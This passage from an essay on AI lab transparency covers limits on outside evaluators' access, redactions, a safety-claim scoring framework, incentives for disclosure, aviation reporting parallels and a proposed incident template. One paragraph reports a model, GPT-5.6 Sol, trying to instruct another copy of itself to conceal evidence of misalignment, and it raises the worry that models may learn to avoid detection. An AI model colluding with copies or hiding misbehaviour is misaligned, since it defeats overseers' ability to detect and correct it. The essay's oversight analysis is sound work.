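| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks | Non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused; whether restrictions affected the conclusions |
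| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Agreed areas of training, testing and internal use, for four months | Confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions and refused confirmations affected the conclusions |

Two of OpenAI's restrictions limit publication of the kind of fact that its own documents tend to omit. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Investigators often learn from such conversations who made a decision or who ignored a warning. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, which would rule out public findings about a prototype like July's. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which has authority over the company, will receive Transluce's findings in full.

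Apollo Research calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency", and has already used it. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo may therefore be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models could act against users or whether safeguards would catch them if they did. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers complain that the programme falls far short of the "employee level" access that Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the pilot because OpenAI chose to run it.

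Anthropic redacted much of METR's first major result, which concerned how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence it had found most informative, which Anthropic said could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

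A House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. On December 4, Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report or the omitted information. White (2026) wrote, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." After that answer, the table cell changes from "open" to "withheld," with White's name and reason added. Members of Parliament still can't check the finding, but they can question the reason.

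Even with the redactions, METR's access revealed that Anthropic was less certain in private than in public about how much AI was speeding up its research, which no analysis of the public wording could have found (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators.

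The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out significant doubt about it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An analyst with only the public version could have correctly coded "not yet by a factor of 2" as an unhedged claim, but could not have known that a hedge had been left out.

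### Samadi's scoring system

*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) offers a more formal method. A reader grades a safety claim from 0 to 4 in eight categories, then weights the grades to get a score out of 100. Safeguards and residual risk together count for 18 points, and evidence about capabilities counts for 14. The threat, the threshold for action, governance, and monitoring after release count for 12 each. The last two categories, the definition of what the claim covers and openness about uncertainty and redactions, count for 10 each.

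Samadi applies the method to OpenAI's promise to publish test results for major releases. The promise scores 3 for governance, because the framework describes reviewers and possible outside checks, and 2 for safeguards, because it doesn't explain how outsiders could judge whether the safeguards are adequate. The total score is 61. Samadi rates confidence in the evidence separately, as "medium", because a document can clearly describe evidence that outsiders can't inspect.

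That separation is the framework's best feature. Samadi also gives a lab partial credit for redactions it explains, but little or no credit for facts it doesn't report.

The total score is less useful, because a document that scored 4 in every category except governance, where it scored 0, would get 88 out of 100 without identifying anybody who judged the evidence. If one reader graded every category one step higher than another, their totals would be 25 points apart, and Samadi doesn't test whether separate readers agree. Samadi also warns that a lab could game the checklist by mentioning all eight topics without connecting them, for example by listing a threshold that triggers no decision. Because the framework is for safety claims, it has no category for who knew about a failure and when.

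### The cost of candour

This scrutiny could backfire, because labs will learn to disclose less if readers punish them for frank wording. A lab that writes "we did not run our monitors" gives critics a quotation and opposing lawyers evidence.

A simple calculation makes the incentive clearer. Suppose that disclosing a problem costs a lab D. Staying silent costs it H, but only if the truth comes out, which has probability q. A lab that cares only about these costs will disclose the problem when

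D < q × H

If disclosure costs a lab $10 million in lost business and being caught concealing the information costs $50 million, the lab will disclose when the chance of being caught is above 20%. If hostile coverage doubles the cost of disclosure, the chance has to be above 40%. The objection is right that hostile coverage discourages disclosure. But evaluators and whistleblowers can raise the chance of exposure, and regulators can raise the cost of concealment. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would add little to the $50 million in this example.

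Readers can help by not assuming that a lab is worse because it admits more faults. OpenAI told METR about incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol, including the model's attempts to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR considered it "a reassuring sign" that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour. METR also said it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

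Taken too far, this reasoning would turn every admission into good news. METR argues that evaluators need deep access to a lab's internal systems to tell better behaviour from better hiding. Readers without that access can still judge the conduct and the disclosure separately, for example by criticising OpenAI for not running its monitors in July and giving it credit for admitting this in August.

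Aviation regulators have dealt with the same problem. Since 1976, American pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers have been able to report near misses and their own mistakes to a system that NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule and reported it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though the FAA can still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

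A separate FAA programme for companies is a closer parallel to the labs' situation. An airline can avoid a civil penalty if it reports its own inadvertent violation before the FAA learns of it, stops the violation at once and fixes the cause. After an accident, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. People suing for damages can use its investigators' factual findings as evidence but not the board's conclusions, so the board can write frankly about causes without deciding who pays.

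None of these programmes protects an airline that misleads its passengers. A system card is a public document that helps to sell a product, so the comparison supports protecting confidential reports of faults but not tolerating misleading cards. Accident investigators can also examine the wreckage and flight recorders directly. Labs control most of their own records, so protecting labs without inspecting them would let them off too lightly.

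California already has parts of such a system. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, and from 2027 state officials must publish anonymised summaries every year. If employees who work on catastrophic risk report a danger, the law protects them from retaliation. But it doesn't guarantee a lighter penalty for a lab that reports its own breach.

A standard reporting template would also make candour cheaper. If every lab has to state who decided, a frank answer no longer stands out, while an empty cell does. The template could require:

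- the role that made each important decision, the date, and the main alternative it rejected;
- the date on which each team involved first had the relevant information;
- a mark of "withheld" or "unknown" in every empty cell, with a reason and the name of any outside body that holds the full version;
- a correction of any earlier public statement that proved wrong.

A redacted form can still be useful. Samadi suggests that a lab withholding details should identify the threshold status, the body that made the decision, the remaining risk and the reason for the redaction. California already requires developers to describe and justify their redactions as far as they safely can.

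The template should have no box for fault and no names of junior staff. Regulators could waive penalties for inadvertent errors that a lab corrects promptly, and keep them for deliberate falsehoods. Courts could still use the facts, so people harmed by a model would not lose evidence. Company lawyers would probably make the answers as bland as they could, but they would have little room to do so if each entry had to include a role and a time. An entry might read, "The on-call team saw the alert at 14:10 on June 3. At 15:00 the head of research security let the test continue, without knowing about a similar alert in May." This entry assigns no blame, and a regulator could immediately ask why the May alert had not reached the head of research security.
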